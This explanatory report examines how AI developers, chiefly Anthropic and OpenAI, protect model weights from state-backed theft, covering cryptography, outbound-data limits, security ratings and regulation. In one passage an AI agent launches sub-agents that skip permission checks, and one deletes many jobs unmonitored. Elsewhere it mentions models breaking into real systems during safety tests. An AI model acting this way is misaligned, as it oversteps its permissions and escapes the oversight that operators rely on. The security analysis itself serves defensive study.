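Breaking public-key cryptography would probably not help a thief who had copied only an encrypted disk, as long as the disk's key was stored elsewhere. But a spy who had recorded the weights as they travelled between data centres might be able to decrypt the whole file. The recording could include the public-key messages that set up the connection, and breaking those would reveal the symmetric key used to encrypt the weights. The file's size would offer no protection, because the company itself sent the terabyte of data and the spy only had to store it.

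Switching to new encryption protects future transfers but not existing recordings. It would be sensible for a company to find out which models it has sent over connections protected only by older methods, and to assume that any recordings of those transfers may one day be readable. Carrying weights between sites on encrypted drives, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for SL5, would avoid the problem if the keys don't travel over such connections either.

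The delay reduces the commercial value of what the spy gets, but it doesn't make a model that can help someone build a weapon any less dangerous.

Public-key cryptography also produces the digital signatures that computers use to check software and that AI chips use to prove what they are running. An attacker who could forge those signatures might immediately be able to install his own code or trick a company's systems into releasing the weights to an unprotected machine. The NSA warned that signature checks built into hardware are particularly hard to update and that some devices will need replacing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Chips bought now for confidential computing could therefore become a weak point if they rely on a vulnerable signature method.

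The new findings are an extreme example of a small, valuable secret. A description of a mathematical weakness might fit on a few pages, and a spy could memorise the main idea. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings, but limiting uploads could not prevent a leak. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

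### Whether anyone can keep weights from a determined state

In 2024 RAND stated that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. Some of its experts doubted that any defence would ever be enough.

Pessimists can point to past attacks on American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. All had strong reasons to invest in security, but attackers still got in. A defender has to protect every route, including its suppliers and staff, because an attacker with a thousand people and a billion dollars can try them all. AI companies also have to keep their models running for customers and researchers. Under commercial pressure, they may replace the strictest measures with cheaper ones and assume these work equally well.

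Optimists can reply that RAND was describing a gap in available products, which could be filled. It deliberately left out measures that would need new research or might prove infeasible, and by 2026 it thought that companies could build highly secure data centres for running models with proven technology. Some famous breaches also had ordinary causes. The CIA's task force found that users had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, so the theft is weak evidence of how well a strict system would hold.

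Even the most capable states can mount only a handful of OC5 operations at a time, and each use of a zero-day risks exposing the vulnerability. A state may also prefer cheaper methods, such as distillation or hiring a company's former employees. But distillers can't query a model that its developer keeps private, so theft may be the only way to get it.

Government help could improve AI companies' chances of preventing theft. According to Gupta, Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, argues that these companies need specialised security expertise and classified assessments of the threats they face. Such help would be of limited use to a company that worries about its own government.

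Part of the disagreement is about how long the protection has to last. Suppose a very well-defended company has a 20% chance of losing a model's weights to a state each year. It would have a 64% chance of keeping them for two years, by which time much of their commercial value would be gone. If the model were dangerous enough to need protection for five years, the company would have a 33% chance of keeping the weights that long.

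## What AI companies do and how outsiders rate it

Anthropic says it can't yet stop a capable state that sets out to steal its weights. It also publishes a good deal about its defences, including a working limit on outgoing data, the defence that depends most on the weights being large.

### Anthropic's output limits

In May 2025 Anthropic began using stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that might help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The ASL scale is Anthropic's own and doesn't correspond to RAND's security levels. The protections for weights included requiring two people to approve sensitive access, controlling the software on employees' computers, and limiting how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights.

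Anthropic said that stealing such large files should cause unusual traffic, which its security systems can detect and block. At first, its limits on outgoing data therefore served partly to detect attempted theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who controlled much of its systems would have great difficulty removing the weights unnoticed. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect other attacks.

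Anthropic hasn't published the rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. But its February 2026 risk report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", which is some evidence that leading models haven't shrunk too much for this defence to work. Stealing a two-terabyte model would take at least a month if no more than 67 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed. That is about 6 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections. If the thief could compress the weights 14-fold, as researchers did with a small model, the limit would have to be under 5 gigabytes a day for the theft to still take a month.

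The same report lists nine other controls. For example, software stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's protected area, and staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The system also rejects sensitive requests from unapproved locations, so a stolen login shouldn't work from an attacker's own network.

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most attackers outside governments, such as criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes:

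- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights

The last exclusion could cover many people, because Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If "insiders" includes those companies' staff, anyone there who can request access to the relevant machines is also outside the scope. A cap on network traffic helps least against these people, since some of them may be able to reach the hardware.

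### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. More capable models would need stricter protections, including against the theft of their weights.

Version 3, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company had hoped its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but they hadn't. He also argued that Anthropic would lose its credibility in discussions of risk if it stopped while others carried on. The company says it will still keep to the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. Transformer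 objected that Anthropic was saying it "cannot" do something it had chosen not to do.

The new policy also replaced fixed lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found too rigid. The company still promises protections at least as rigorous as those it had in February 2026, but it doesn't guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. So Anthropic still uses the output limits but can replace them with something it considers equally good.

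Anthropic has tightened its security since then. In April 2026 it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Fewer people and programs now have permanent access to systems that hold weights, and the company's computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. The block complements the rate limit by leaving a thief fewer routes out and the company fewer connections to watch, although the connections that carry answers to customers have to stay open.

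On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. Amodei also said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. That is encouraging, but attackers may have been able to exploit many of those flaws before they were fixed.

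### What is still missing at Anthropic

Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, again excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can stop them yet. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic lists ten controls and withholds caveats about six of them. Readers can't tell which six, so they don't know whether the output limits have an undisclosed weakness.

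The report also describes two failures of access control. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. They got answers from the model but not its weights. In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletions.

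Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because it is adding computing power from several suppliers, some with weaker security than others. Blocking other ways to copy a model, such as distillation, also gives rivals more reason to steal the weights.

Anthropic's public roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for most of its listed security improvements. The company also wants central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour. In May 2026 it doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such isolation would slow its work, but the prototypes lacked matching physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

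Anthropic had also built a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. The method resembles one that Rinberg and colleagues proposed for finding stolen data hidden in answers, although Anthropic's stated aim is to make sure nobody has tampered with them.

### What other developers say

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models, but said it was not responding to a specific incident. Its internal systems stay offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection, and staff use biometric checks to enter restricted areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI also divides its projects into "tents". Employees developing its o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for it. Keeping systems offline mainly protects weights, while the tents mainly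 protect algorithmic insights.

Other American developers have published less detailed goals. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are recommendations for the industry and don't show what level Google has reached. In 2025 xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Meta promised to guard against the theft of models it judged too dangerous to release, but only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

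Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so their secrets are mostly know-how. DeepSeek reportedly makes employees hand over their passports, and China has reportedly advised AI specialists not to visit the United States or its allies unless necessary. Both measures make it harder for a foreign company or spy agency to learn what these people know, though they would do little to protect model weights.

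### How outsiders rate the companies

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The table compares this with two earlier estimates.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 | Most leading companies are between SL2 and SL3. | An informed guess |
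| May 2025 | Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force | Most are finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. A few may have begun on SL4, and some are much lower. | Her own estimate |
| December 2026 | Assessments reported by the Financial Times | OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below SL3. | Two unnamed people familiar with the matter |

Ladish gave his estimate in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). In another talk, *Security* (2025), Thiergart added that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. SL2 already forbids this, so some companies may have had very basic gaps in their security.

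The three estimates differ surprisingly little, even though Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. The companies may still have made progress, because the levels are so wide that a company can fix thousands of flaws without reaching the next one. But over the same period the models became far more valuable to steal.

The December rating is hard to evaluate because press accounts leave out who made the assessments, when, and what the assessors could inspect. Reuters could not verify the rating, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. Rosen, a former White House official, now directs research at an AI policy think tank.

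Anthropic's documents support her view. SL3 includes protection against insiders, but Anthropic says it doesn't yet protect against insiders who can access the systems that process the weights. So it seems to fall short of SL3 by its own account, whatever the unnamed assessors found. OpenAI's published measures don't allow a similar check.

Neither company appears to have publicly disputed the rating. Protothema reports that Anthropic called for more investment against state-backed threats and said that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and requires cooperation with the government. A spokesperson also cited the delayed training run and strict limits on using its development computers, according to ynet. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

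### Why outsiders can verify so little

Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their security secret, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers. But this secrecy leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company is withholding information to protect the weights or its own reputation.

Trusted reviewers can get around this problem if they have enough access. The evaluation group METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on AI that automates research. METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders would learn much more from a similar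 test of the controls on weights than from a list of those controls, even if the testers published only a summary.

After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during safety tests, Rep. Casar's office asked which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach. A follow-up letter said Anthropic hadn't fully answered.

Anthropic now supports giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this, including who would pay the evaluators and how to keep them independent. The evaluators' value for weight security would depend on whether they could test the defences or only read about them.

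### Why companies stop short of SL5

Tighter security slows research because fewer people can work with the weights and teams share fewer ideas. Rosen said stricter protection would make models harder to fine-tune and improve, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

Rivals that don't accept the same delay can overtake a company that does. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, similarly argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company could realistically adopt a measure alone if it slowed research by 50% or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor.

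Much of the harm from a theft would also fall on other people. Suppose that better security costs a company $3 billion and reduces the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The company would gain:

0.2 × $5 billion − $3 billion = −$2 billion

Society as a whole, including the company, would gain:

0.2 × $55 billion − $3 billion = $8 billion

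These figures are invented, but they show why even a well-run company may spend too little on security. The incentive is weaker still if nobody finds out about the theft, since the company's reputation then doesn't suffer. Ladish thought companies had enough reason to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not SL5, which he guessed might take a third of an AI company's budget.

Governments also have expertise that companies lack, such as long experience of vetting staff and building secure sites. But Thiergart warned that companies couldn't simply copy government methods. Many of their researchers aren't US citizens, security clearances take too long, and few engineers would move to a remote data centre. Strict limits on what each researcher can see would also slow research too much. She suggested rewarding companies for better security, for instance with cheaper electricity or exemptions from some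 building rules.

Anthropic thinks its AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027, which would make the weights far more valuable to a state. But the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 just to have companies ready to start a six-month move to SL5.

### The case against despair

Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think that companies can't protect AI from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts most of their evidence but thinks they set the wrong goal, because companies need to protect only the weights of the few models whose theft would matter most, rather than every system and idea.

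His argument relies partly on the size of the weights. He says that writing down a trillion parameters by hand, one per second, would take hundreds of thousands of years. The correct figure is about 32,000, but his point holds. Computers are much faster, but engineers can limit how fast data leave them. He imagines data centres whose cables carry only approved kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily limit. Anything else would trigger a careful review. By contrast, he expects protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much.

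Brundage also points out that security sometimes works. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and the organisations that underpin secure web browsing routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. These comparisons are helpful but imperfect, because the owner of a copied file might not notice the theft, as the owner of a stolen bomb would. The most valuable keys can also stay offline most of the time, while a commercial model has to be online to serve customers.

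He thinks governments and companies could make security much cheaper by sharing research costs. He would start with confidential computing that works for very large models and with free, well-tested software for using models without copying their weights.

Despite the pessimistic title of his talk, Ladish considers weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because he thinks it requires no fundamentally new science. But he doubts that companies will do enough under current incentives. He notes that China stole plans for the F-35 fighter partly by attacking less secure contractors, even though the US government had strong reasons to protect them. He favors a partnership in which the government provides money and expertise.

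Both men think engineers could protect the weights of the most important models. They differ mainly in how likely they think it is that somebody will pay for it in time. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading company will make some sacrifice without being forced to. But the delay is small compared with a third of the budget, and Amodei himself is asking for binding rules.

### What the law requires

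The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. A draft from March had set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each company choose which attackers it aims to stop, as long as these include outsiders without state backing and insiders. It calls for encryption and strict control of access to unreleased weights, and mentions limits on output rates as a way to make theft harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

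The code doesn't require companies to protect a model from theft if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how developers protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could therefore steal a model and run it in secret for years without the developer having to report the theft, even if the developer knew about it.

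Laws like these have probably encouraged companies to write frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But a framework is easy to write. METR (2025) has even published an example, based mainly on the European code, with placeholders for a company to fill in.

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the US government how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule from the same month would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

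Federal law still seems to let the companies largely decide how much protection to use. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said in December 2026 that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Amodei's proposal would make companies assess security risks before they train a new model or start using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most capable models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks.

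Governments enforce security in older industries in several ways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants at least every three years. American hospitals have to assess the risks to patients' data and choose reasonable safeguards, and regulators often investigate only after a breach. High-risk chemical plants had to submit security plans and accept inspections until Congress let the rules lapse in 2023. The European and Californian rules for AI most resemble the hospital rules, because each company chooses its own safeguards. But hospitals usually have to tell patients about a breach, while an AI company whose weights are stolen may not have to tell anyone. The nuclear approach would suit weights better, because a mock attack can reveal a weakness before a thief finds it.
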